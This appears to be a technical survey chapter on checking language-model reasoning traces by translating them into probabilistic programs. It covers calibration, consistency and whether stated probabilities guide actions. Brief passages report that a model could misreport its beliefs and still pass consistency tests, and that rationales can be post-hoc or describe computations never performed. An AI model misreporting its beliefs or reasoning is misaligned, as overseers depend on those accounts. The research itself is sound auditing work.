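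- **Predict the next toss.** A model that aims to be right should answer "heads" every time, which is correct 70% of the time. Answering "heads" on a random 70% of occasions would be correct only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The ideal token probability for "heads" is therefore 100%.
- **State the probability of heads.** The accurate answer is "70%".

A model could handle all three requests about the same coin perfectly and still give three different numbers. When it completes a sentence, the result also depends on what people bother to mention. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of yellow ones. When a model answers a question, its token probabilities don't show how confident it is. If two models' best guess at someone's date of birth is 22 March 1958, both should give that date every time, even if one is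 nearly certain and the other is mostly guessing.

Wording causes a further problem, because the model splits the probability of a single event between phrasings such as "heads" and "it came up heads", and it isn't clear where to count "probably heads". This problem affects the 0.86 that Richardson and colleagues assigned to the statement that the members of The Police were musicians. The number would have been lower if the model's confidence in the fact had been the same but there had been several good ways to word it.

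Wagner and Abend allow an exception to this argument for models trained specifically to estimate probabilities. Suppose the training penalises the squared difference between the token probability of "yes", q, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. A token probability from such a model is therefore an estimate of the event's probability. General-purpose assistants are mostly trained to give good answers, so their token probabilities usually aren't estimates of this kind.

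Asking for the probability at least gets an answer to the right question, though the answer may be poor. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated. For example, events a model puts at 80% may happen much less often. They regard this as a fault in the model that better training can fix. Poor calibration also matters less for a rationale program, which keeps the argument's own numbers even if they are wrong.

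### Whether the numbers fit together

A probabilistic program defines a single distribution, but the probabilities a language model gives in response to separate questions may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the model gives 10% as the base rate for bridges opening on time, 60% as the share of on-time projects whose contractor has a record like this one, and 20% as the share of late projects whose contractor does. These numbers imply a 25% chance of opening on time given the record. If the model gives 40% when asked for that chance directly, no program can reproduce all four numbers, and the translator has to leave one out.

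Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models against ten rules of this kind. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another is that two phrasings of the same question get the same answer. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, this is

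−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues counted a violation from there upwards. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, reached this threshold on 58% of the checks of opposites and 56% of the checks of paraphrases, using questions from prediction markets.

More consistent forecasters were often more accurate, though this depended on the rule. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Violations of the rule that P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster can pass several of the checks just by answering 50% to everything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted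 GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree with one another, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) notes that larger models break the rules of probability less often than smaller ones, but newer models still break them. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, nearly every combination of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half of the sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% when the question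 described the same toll as reaching four figures. When they asked all the questions in a set in one chat, contradictions fell to 10% of sets for Gemini and one set for Gemma 4 31B.

Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, as a contradiction, so the rates for separate chats exaggerate the problem. Gemini's forecasts of 50% for a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election and 55% for any other result count as a contradiction, but they score only 0.0025 by the betting formula, well inside the 2024 tolerance. Some of the contradictions are serious, though. The Taiwan forecasts score 0.08, about eight times that tolerance. The improvement within one chat is also less impressive than it looks, since a model that can see its previous answer of 35% only needs to subtract it from 100.

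### Whether models update correctly

A model also has to combine the numbers in its rationale. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, so that the models couldn't rely on facts from their training. The prompt gave each protein's prior probability, the distributions of its properties and the results of some experiments, and the model had to state the updated probabilities.

Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right protein a probability that was on average at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments. For example, one measurement favoured one protein over another by a likelihood ratio of about 29. All the proteins had started out equally probable, so the correct probabilities were 96.7% and 3.3%, but Gemma 4 31B gave 64% and 36%, as if the ratio were less than 2. With reasoning, it worked through Bayes'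 rule and got the exact answer. The reasoning models' remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the end.

A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this, but in the example that Filbry and colleagues examined, it could not run code. The summary of its reasoning describes drawing samples and averaging them, which the model could not have done. The model then gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave 27%. A translator who saw only the first rationale could not tell that the sensible method it describes had not produced the number.

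The other test was a game of 20 Questions about animals, and it is closer to checking a rationale because every number came from the model. Filbry and colleagues asked the model how well each animal fitted all the answers so far, then compared its estimates with the result of applying Bayes' rule to its probabilities for each answer separately. Reasoning brought the two much closer, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the runs without reasoning used token probabilities and the runs with reasoning used stated ones, so this difference may explain part of the improvement. The protein test is better evidence that reasoning helps because it used stated probabilities throughout.

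### Repairing numbers that conflict

When a model's probabilities contradict each other, someone has to decide which to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes an election forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it wrong.

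Yuan and colleagues use the reasoning behind each forecast to decide how to revise it. They took questions from a public forecasting benchmark, generated related ones, and had GPT-5.1 answer each separately after searching the web. A smaller model then took the whole group's forecasts and reasoning as input and revised each forecast. They obtained the revised forecasts from the probabilities this model assigned to the tokens "yes" and "no". This is legitimate here because they had trained the smaller model using squared error against real outcomes.

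The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When the smaller model saw the forecasts without the reasoning, they became almost as consistent as they had with it, but the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The reasoning given with a forecast therefore contains useful information that isn't in the number.

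Consistency seems to have contributed little to the accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also trained a version with no penalty for contradictions, and its Brier score improved by 9.7%. Another version received ten separate attempts at the same question and no related questions, and improved by 8.9%. Neither figure differs significantly from 9.3%. The text also included evidence from the web searches, so the smaller model may have gained more from the facts than from the arguments. Reasons can also help another model forecast better even if they did not influence the original forecast.

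A program with repaired numbers is no longer a rationale program. The contradiction is itself a finding about the rationale, so whoever is checking the rationale should record it before anyone fixes it.

### Whether stated probabilities guide actions

A model could state consistent probabilities that have no effect on its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked each model for the probability of a disease. In a separate chat, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or decline to decide.

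Consider all the patients for whom a model says 30%. It may treat a missed disease as much worse than a false alarm, and it may choose partly at random, but neither tells it which of these patients are ill. If 30% sums up everything it knows about each of them, the patients it diagnoses should turn out to be ill no more often than the ones it clears. In symbols, with θ for the outcome, p for the belief and a for the action,

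P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p)

If half of the diagnosed patients are ill but only a sixth of the others are, then the model had information that the 30% estimate didn't reflect. The test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs different mistakes, provided that it weighs them the same way for every patient. The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate either, so a model that gives 60% whenever the true figure is 30% can still pass.

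Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed. To measure how much information the stated probability left out, they predicted the disease from that probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others, with wide margins of error.

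A second test checked whether a higher stated probability moves a model towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. It is necessary because a model that states random numbers and acts at random would pass the first test. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with passing, and one, Llama on infant fever, failed. Passing both tests shows only that the model behaves like some reasonable agent with the beliefs it states. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

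They also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other, by comparing the probability of disease with the weighted average of its probabilities under each possible value of a further fact about the patient. Models that did well on the tests of action didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore act on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other, so a translator needs to check both whether the model acts on its stated probabilities and whether they are consistent.

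### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reveals imperfectly. They gave a model 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the prompts asked for a probability in different formats, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision.

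They then fitted a behavioural model in which a single number z between 0 and 1 represents the belief in each case. The stated probability varies around z, and the chance of a "yes" to decision j follows

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z

where αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for that decision, the same in every case, and βⱼ is positive. If the language model had no stable belief, estimating z from some of its answers would not help to predict the rest. For the most capable models, it helped a great deal. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions usually put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power, above chance, that all the other answers gave together.

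Weaker models also responded inconsistently to equivalent prompts. A model should act at the same probability whether it is told to act above one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to treating all three prompts the same way.

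Yamin and colleagues, who include Bryan Wilder, find that stated probabilities always leave something out, while Smolin and Wilder find that one stated probability is nearly as good as 15 other answers. The results are compatible because the two papers measured different things. Yamin and colleagues tested whether the model's action gives information about the patient beyond the stated probability, a test that fails if anything detectable is missing. Smolin and Wilder measured how well a belief predicts the model's other answers, and the share of over 90% that they report leaves room for a gap.

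The two studies also treat noise differently. Suppose a model's behaviour fits a belief of 34%, but it writes 30% on some runs and 40% on others. An action in a separate chat that depends on the 34% will carry information missing from the written number, so the model fails the test of Yamin and colleagues. Smolin and Wilder would regard the same variation as error in measuring a sound belief. When they applied the earlier test to their inferred beliefs instead of the stated numbers, the capable models' actions usually carried little additional information. They also used some newer models, which may account for part of the difference.

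None of these tests examines the reasons behind a probability. A model's 60% estimate for the bridge could predict all its decisions about the project even if the contractor's record had no effect on that estimate.

### When to ask for the numbers

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times without settling on a probability, then asked repeatedly for the probability from the end of each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had followed. This affects how a translator should collect numbers. If the translator asks in a new chat how much a good record matters for a bridge, the answer may come from different reasoning than the rationale gives.

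Asking in the original chat has the opposite problem, because the model can see its conclusion. If it has already written 60%, the base rate is 10%, and the permit's ratio is 2, then the record needs a ratio of 6.75 to produce that 60%. When asked what it meant by "strong evidence", the model could work backwards to 6.75, and the program would then confirm the answer it was supposed to check.

It is better to cut the rationale off just before the conclusion and then ask for the numbers, as Smolin and Wilder did with their reasoning. The prompt then contains the same reasons but no stated answer for the model to match. The translator can ask for the base rate and the two ratios several times and run the program with each set to see how much the implied answer varies.

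## Running a chain of thought as a probabilistic program

Once the steps, links and numbers are known, the translator can write and run the program. Richardson and colleagues designed a small Python-like language for this, called Copper, in which each step of the trace becomes a line of code. It is the most direct attempt to treat a chain of thought as a program, and it shows how much the result depends on choices that the trace doesn't specify.

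### The parts of a Copper program

The main example in Richardson and colleagues is the question about The Police and lawful arrests. The model's trace has three steps, and the third depends on the other two. In the notation used earlier for the bridge, the program is:

```
step1 = flip(0.86)        # the members were musicians
step2 = flip(0.96)        # only officers perform lawful arrests
if step1 and step2:
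    step3 = flip(0.53)    # so the answer is no
    if step3: return "no"
    else: raise ValueError
else:
    raise ValueError
```

Each step is a random variable that comes out true or false. The `if` statement records which steps the conclusion depends on, and the program returns the answer. If any step fails, the program raises an exception, a Python error that stops normal execution. Copper also has `observe`, which works as it did for the bridge. Another construct represents alternatives of which exactly one can be true, and `Factor` calculates a new probability from several others.

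The program doesn't use the content of the steps. If someone replaced the second step with "Paris is in France" and kept the 0.96, the result would be the same. The program also runs even though the trace leaves out a premise the argument needs, that the musicians were not also police officers. A logic solver of the kind VeriCoT uses would have flagged that gap. Copper represents whether the premises support the conclusion only through the number on the last step, 0.53.

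### Weighted model counting

Copper calculates its results exactly, using *weighted model counting*. This method goes through every combination of true and false values, keeps the ones that satisfy a logical formula, multiplies the probabilities within each one, and adds the products. Here "model" is the logical term for a combination that satisfies the formula, not a language model.

*Reasoning with Probabilities* (Salmani and Derkinderen, 2026) gives an example with two variables, which can stand for a cloudy sky (probability 0.5) and a running sprinkler (probability 0.3). The formula is "it is cloudy or the sprinkler is off".

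| Cloudy | Sprinkler on | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| True | False | True | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| False | True | False | Not counted |
| False | False | True | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

The three weights add up to 0.85, which is the probability that the formula is true.

For The Police, the three steps give eight combinations of true and false, and the program returns "no" only when all three steps are true. That combination has a weight of 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53, or 0.4376. The other seven add up to 0.5624, the probability of an exception. More than two thirds of that comes from the combination in which both premises are true and the last step fails, which has a weight of 0.388.

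An auditor who is certain that only officers perform lawful arrests can add this as an observation, `observe(step2)`. Copper then divides 0.4376 by 0.96, the total weight of the combinations in which step 2 is true, and the result rises to 0.456.

The number of combinations doubles with every step, so a trace with 30 steps has over a billion. Copper avoids listing them by turning the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. In the sprinkler example, adding 0.5 for "cloudy" and 0.7 for "sprinkler off" gives an impossible 1.2, because it double-counts the days when both are true. The formula can be rewritten as "cloudy, or else not cloudy and the sprinkler is off", where the two cases can't overlap, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, as before. Each "or" can become an addition once its cases exclude each other, and each "and" can become a multiplication once its parts have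 no variable in common.

Salmani and Derkinderen also show that computing the probability of reaching a given state in a random process without loops reduces to a count of this kind. This suits Copper, which has no loops and reduces every query to whether the program reaches a particular line.

### Two sets of numbers for one trace

The 0.4376 comes from token probabilities. The model's stated confidences in the steps were 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80, and with these the same program returns "no" with probability 0.504. Neither 0.4376 nor 0.504 is the probability that the members of The Police could not perform lawful arrests.

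The first figure measures how likely the model is to write the trace. Richardson and colleagues prove that if each flip uses the probability the model gave that step, given the earlier ones, the chance of avoiding an exception equals the probability that the model produces the whole trace. The proof is just the chain rule of probability. On this reading, the model would write these exact three steps on about 44% of attempts.

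The stated confidences are at least about whether the steps are true. If the three steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.504. The answer could still be "no" if one of them fails, so 0.504 is the minimum probability of "no". Without independence, the minimum is lower. Adams and Levine (1975) define a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false, and state a theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. That sum is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 here, so the steps guarantee only that "no" has a probability of at least 0.4.

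The 0.80 is also ambiguous. It could be the model's confidence that "no" follows from the two premises, in which case multiplying is right. But a question about confidence in "so the answer is no" might well be taken to mean confidence in the answer itself. That number would already include doubts about the premises, so multiplying it by 0.70 and 0.90 would count them twice. If a translator reported a 30-point mismatch between 0.80 and 0.504, it might come only from misreading the 0.80.

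Independence is also doubtful because errors in early steps carry forward into later ones. Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues raise this objection in *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* and argue that a model can therefore seem certain at each step and still be unreliable overall. They instead use a hidden Markov model, which treats the correctness of the reasoning as an unobserved state that persists from step to step.

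### What the sensitivities tell an auditor

Copper can also calculate how much the result changes when one of the numbers changes. With the token probabilities, the result's sensitivity to the last step is about 0.826, so raising that step's probability from 0.53 to 0.54 raises the result by about 0.008. The paper gives the sensitivities for the token probabilities, and the same calculation works for the stated confidences.

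| Step | Sensitivity with token probabilities | Sensitivity with stated confidences |
|---|---|---|
| The members were musicians | 0.509 | 0.72 |
| Only officers perform lawful arrests | 0.456 | 0.56 |
| So the answer is no | 0.826 | 0.63 |

An auditor with limited time would check the step with the highest sensitivity first. In this trace, that step is the conclusion if the sensitivities are computed from token probabilities, but if they are computed from stated confidences, it is the claim that the members were musicians, which anyone can look up in a minute.

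In this program, the sensitivities add nothing to the list of probabilities. When every step has to hold, each sensitivity is the product of the other steps' probabilities, so the least probable step always has the highest sensitivity. Sensitivities are more useful when different paths to the conclusion share steps. Suppose a conclusion follows from A and B or, separately, from A and C, where A has a probability of 0.9 and B and C have 0.5 each. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.675. Here the most probable step, A, has the highest sensitivity, at 0.75, while B and C have 0.45 each.

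All of these sensitivities describe the program, not the language model, which might have answered "no" even without the sentence about musicians.

### When a step fails

If the program had returned "yes" whenever a step failed, "yes" would have been the more probable answer under the token probabilities, by 56% to 44%, although nothing in the trace supports it. If The Police had not been musicians, it would not follow that they could arrest people. Raising an exception avoids this fallacy because it means only that this argument gives no answer.

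In the bridge program, by contrast, the first line covers both outcomes, and the other lines give the probability of the evidence under each. When the program returns 40% for "on time", the remaining 60% is therefore the probability that the bridge is late. Copper's 0.5624 can't be read as the probability of the opposite answer.

Using exceptions makes mismatches harder to find. A Copper program built from a trace with one answer returns that answer or nothing, so it can never support a different one. Conditioning on no exception gives that answer a probability of 100%, whatever the step probabilities were. Only the score is left to compare, and it isn't clear how low it has to be to count against the model. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of only 0.60.

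### The length confound

To get more than one answer into a program, Richardson and colleagues prompt the model to write several reasoning paths in one response, numbering the steps and noting which depend on which. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car. One path says that kayaks are 14 to 18 feet long and car interiors 6 to 8 feet, so the answer is no. The other says that some cars have roof racks, so the answer is yes. (A kayak on a roof rack isn't in the car, but the program has no way to take this into account.)

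| Path | Step scores | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.839, 0.99, 0.951 | 0.790 | 0.924 |
| Yes | 0.921, 0.92 | 0.847 | 0.920 |

The average is the geometric mean, the value that would give the same product if every step had it. The "no" path has a slightly higher average per step but a lower product, because it has three steps instead of two.

The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Let a chain have n steps, and let m be the average logarithm of their probabilities, which is negative. The logarithm of the product is n × m, so chain 1 has the higher product when

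n₁ × m₁ > n₂ × m₂

Writing each m as −|m| and multiplying both sides by −1 reverses the inequality, and dividing gives

n₁ / n₂ < |m₂| / |m₁|

For the kayak, with "no" as chain 1, |m₂| / |m₁| is 0.0828 / 0.0786, or about 1.05. With these averages, the "no" path could outscore the other path only if it were at most 5% longer, but it is 50% longer. With three steps, it would need an average of 0.946 to match the other path's score.

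The step scores in this example were already adjusted for length, since each is an average over the step's tokens. Averaging keeps a step from scoring lower just for being wordy, but it doesn't adjust for the number of steps. It also means the scores are no longer the probabilities of the model writing those steps. The products for the two paths add up to 1.64, but the probabilities of two different traces can't total more than 1, because the model can write only one of them on a given attempt.

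Which answer gets the higher probability also depends on how someone writes the code. According to the paper, exact inference favors "yes", which is true of the two products. But its sketch of the program tests the "no" path first and tries "yes" only if "no" fails. Taken literally, it returns "no" with probability 0.79 and "yes" with probability 0.21 × 0.847, or 0.18. If the two branches were swapped, "yes" would get 0.85 and "no" 0.12, so the result would depend on the order in which the model happened to list its answers.

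There is a similar choice in how to combine several traces that lead to the *same* answer. Suppose a model writes one trace with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2. If the program treats them as exclusive alternatives, the total is 0.5, the chance that a single attempt produces one or the other. Treating them as independent branches gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, the chance that at least one of two separate attempts succeeds. Copper can express both versions, and the paper's appendix proves what each one means.

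### Whether length should count

Favouring short chains doesn't necessarily make a method less accurate. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems from a small reasoning model and tested a popular confidence score, the lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens. Given a right and a wrong chain for the same competition problem, the score ranked the right one higher 58.5% of the time. Choosing the shorter chain did better, at 71.5%. On easier school problems the two methods were about equal. With the effect of length removed, the score did no better than chance on either set. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) also finds that output length is a strong signal of correctness in eight models, some specially trained to reason and some not.

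For checking a rationale, though, multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a problem, because it rewards a model for leaving premises out. Suppose a translator adds the missing premise that the musicians were not also officers and gives it a probability of 0.95. The argument is now more complete, but its score falls from 0.504 to 0.479.

An alternative to multiplying token probabilities is to average their logarithms. A variant of *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing among reasoning chains, does this by dividing the log-probability of the reasoning by its number of tokens. But averages also have a length bias. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that they are higher for chains with longer steps. The first token of a step tends to be improbable, because the reasoning could go in several directions, and it has less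 effect on the average when the step is long. In one of their examples, an eight-token step that begins "But again" has an average log-probability of −2.15, with −6.69 for the first token alone. A 67-token step with the same opening averages −0.41. One of their remedies is to leave the first token of each step out of the average.

### Several candidate answers

Richardson and colleagues use an average in their second version of the kayak example. GPT-4o first lists the candidate answers with a confidence for each, then writes reasons for each answer. It gave "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.7. These confidences serve as the priors, and the step scores as the evidence. Copper converts the scores for each answer to log-odds, averages them, and converts the result back to a probability.

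| Answer | Stated confidence | Step scores | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 0.642, 0.595, 0.698 | 0.646 |
| No | 0.7 | 0.831, 0.733, 0.676 | 0.753 |

The two confidences add up to 1.1, so the program has to combine them into a single prior. The paper leaves the function that does this undefined. If it simply keeps their ratio, the odds of "yes" are

(0.4 / 0.7) × (0.646 / 0.753) ≈ 0.49

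which is a probability of about 33%, leaving 67% for "no".

Pooling removes the penalty for extra steps. Applied to the Llama trace, it gives 0.956 for "no" and 0.920 for "yes", so the path with the better steps wins. But it also rewards padding. Adding a true but irrelevant step to the "yes" path, such as "a kayak is a kind of boat" with a score of 0.99, would raise its pooled score to 0.959, and "yes" would win again. Pooling can also hide a weak premise. Steps with scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5 pool to 0.955, even though an argument that needs all three has about an even chance of failing.

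Bayes' rule worked for the bridge because each likelihood ratio compared the *same* evidence under two hypotheses. This program has the same form, but its score for "yes" covers the reasons the model wrote for "yes", while its score for "no" covers different text. A model that can argue well for either answer would give both sides high scores, and the priors would determine the result.

The order of writing also matters, because the model gives its candidate answers before any reasons and so writes every reason to fit an existing answer. This may be a sensible way to get a good answer from a single response, but the format builds in post-hoc rationalisation, which makes the reasons a poor guide to what led the model to its answer.

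### Robustness margins

When a program has two possible answers, we can also ask how much its numbers would have to change before the other answer scored higher. Richardson and colleagues call the smallest such change the *robustness margin*. They estimate it from the gap between the two answers' scores and how sensitive that gap is to each number, but they don't give a formula.

In the Llama example, the score for "no" is 0.057 lower than the score for "yes" when the step scores are multiplied. Each unit increase in the first step of "no" raises its overall score by 0.99 × 0.951, or 0.94, so that step would have to rise by 0.061, from 0.839 to 0.90, for the two answers to tie. In the GPT-4o example, the stated confidence in "yes" would have to rise from 0.4 to about 0.82, with everything else fixed. Overturning the GPT-4o result by changing one number would therefore take a much larger change.

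Changing several numbers together usually requires smaller changes. The Llama answers would also tie if the numbers for the first and third steps of the "no" path rose to 0.869 and 0.985. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) covers the general problem of finding changes to several parameters that make a query meet a given condition, such as exceeding a threshold.

How the size of a change is measured also matters. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2014) describes a network in which an infinitesimal change to one parameter moves a result by 0.5. There is a limit to how far a result can move, but it applies to relative changes in the odds. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 but makes the odds about ten times higher. A margin of 0.01 may therefore be comfortable for a probability near 0.5 but meaningless for one near 1.

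When checking rationales, a margin is most useful when compared with the variation between translations. If two translators typically differ by 0.1 on a step and a change of 0.06 would reverse the answer, the program doesn't establish which answer the reasons favour. Richardson and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, running the analysis across different program structures and with feedback from several language models. A wide margin doesn't show that the answer is right, because an overconfident model can also produce one.

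Richardson and colleagues establish mathematically what their programs calculate and how likelihood penalises long chains. They report no benchmark accuracy, don't test faithfulness, and describe their applications as ongoing case studies. They say that in ongoing experiments their Bayesian programs have larger margins than programs that use likelihood alone, but they give no figures.

### Programs over tokens and programs over whole thoughts

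Two other projects combine language models with probabilistic programs and are easy to confuse with Copper. Some of Copper's researchers wrote *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026), which starts from ordinary code that a model has written to solve a problem. It turns individual tokens of that code, mostly digits and operators, into random variables, using the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. This produces a distribution over many slightly different programs, and a computer can sample from it without running the language model again.

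In one example from Garg and colleagues, 200 students are split into three groups, two of equal size and a third with 10 fewer students than each of the others. To find the size of the smallest group, the model's code subtracts 10 from 200, divides by 3 and rounds down, which gives 63. The correct answer is 60, and the code would reach it by subtracting 20, because each of the two larger groups has 10 extra students. The method can sample this corrected program, but it can also sample one that adds 10 instead of subtracting it, which gives 70.

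The method keeps the rest of the code fixed when it changes a token. This matches the model's own distribution only if the later tokens don't depend on the one that changed. For example, if the code sets the number of groups to 3 and later divides by 3, changing one 3 leaves the other unchanged. Even so, sampling five extra programs from each one the model wrote raised accuracy on school maths problems from 24.9% to 28.5% for the smallest model tested and from 82.7% to 84.8% for the largest. A verifier scored all six candidates for each problem, compared with one for the baseline, but generating the extra five took almost no extra computation.

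An auditor can't treat the sampled program that gives 60 as the model's reasoning. The original code doesn't include the idea that two groups have 10 extra students each, and the correct 20 came from a random change to one digit. Sampled programs like this show what else the model might have written. A rationale program has to reproduce the model's mistake so that an auditor can find it.

The other project is older. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, proposed probabilistic programs whose random variables are whole strings of text. A simple cascade samples a thought from a language model given the question, then an answer given both. The probability of an answer A to a question Q is a sum over every possible thought T:

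P(A | Q) = Σ P(A | Q, T) × P(T | Q)

Summing over every possible string is infeasible, so practical methods use the single most probable thought or sample several thoughts and take the most common answer. When several traces reach the same answer, Copper's program calculates part of this sum exactly, using only those traces. A cascade treats a thought as one block of text and calls the language model as it runs, while Copper divides a finished trace into steps.

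Cascades can also include a separate yes-or-no variable for each step, representing a verifier's judgement of whether the reasoning up to that point is valid. The program can then condition on every judgement being "yes". This separates how likely the model was to write a step from whether the step is good. Copper uses one variable per step for both, and the variable's meaning depends on which number is supplied. Dohan and colleagues proposed cascades in a position paper and tested them only by sampling complete conversations in a game of Twenty Questions, where a 137-billion-parameter model guessed the answer in 29% of the tasks.

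## Writing a program for the problem, and whether the translator solves it instead

Copper builds its programs from a finished trace. A language model can also write a problem program directly from the question, which produces a second answer to compare with the stated one. This comparison is useful only if the program calculates its answer, rather than returning one the translator had already worked out.

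### Rational meaning construction

The tug-of-war program described earlier comes from a framework that Wong and colleagues call *rational meaning construction*. Its *meaning function* translates each sentence into an expression in a probabilistic programming language, and its *inference function* calculates what follows from all the expressions together. The language model does only the translating. A sentence can have several reasonable translations, and the best one depends on context, so the framework treats its meaning as a probability distribution over expressions.

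Besides observations and queries, a sentence can supply a definition, which adds a term that later sentences can use, such as "the faculty team". For the tug-of-war, the researchers wrote the underlying program by hand and put it in Codex's prompt with a few example translations, so the prompt showed which functions were available. Codex translated "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh" as the negation of a function for winning against someone. The translation left out "even working as a team" because the program has no variable for how well teammates cooperate.

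Codex also had to turn vague words into numbers. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9, and "several of the faculty" as at least three people. Strength in this program has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so about 31% of players count as pretty strong. Laziness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 10% are real slackers. Wong and colleagues accept that such thresholds are arbitrary and say only that Codex picks reasonable ones.

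Once the sentences are in the program, inference can connect facts that no sentence connects, as in the necklace example. In the story, the newcomer Gabe unexpectedly beats Josh. Gabe may be strong, or Josh may have been lazy in that match. Adding a sentence that Josh often slacks off lowers the program's estimate of Gabe's strength, while adding one that Josh rarely does raises it.

### The Model Synthesis Architecture

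A hand-written program can't use information it has no variable for. The tug-of-war program, for example, has no variable for a pulled muscle. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, therefore had a language model write a new program for each situation. Their system, the *Model Synthesis Architecture*, uses Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, and the probabilistic language WebPPL. In one case, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on. The system handles this in five stages.

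1. Parse. The language model translates each observation and question into code. The code for this sentence uses functions for pulling a muscle and for winning a match, although neither exists yet.
2. Add background knowledge. The model writes a description in plain English of everything that might matter. Here it includes that such injuries are rare, that they weaken an athlete in later matches, and that stronger athletes probably try harder.
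3. Draw the dependency graph. Along with the description, the model lists each variable and what it depends on. Pulling strength in a match depends on the athlete's underlying strength, effort in that match, and earlier injuries. The researchers included this stage because the programs then followed the descriptions more closely.
4. Write the program. The model defines every function that the earlier stages mentioned.
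5. Infer. WebPPL runs the program by rejection sampling, the same method that worked for the bridge.

In the notation of the bridge program, the part about Kay's shoulder looks roughly like this:

```
injured_in(athlete, match) = flip(0.05)
factor(athlete, match)     = 0.7 if injured earlier else 1
pull(athlete, match)       = strength(athlete) * effort(athlete, match)
                             * factor(athlete, match)
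observe(injured_in("Kay", 1) and beats("Kay", "Avery", 1))
```

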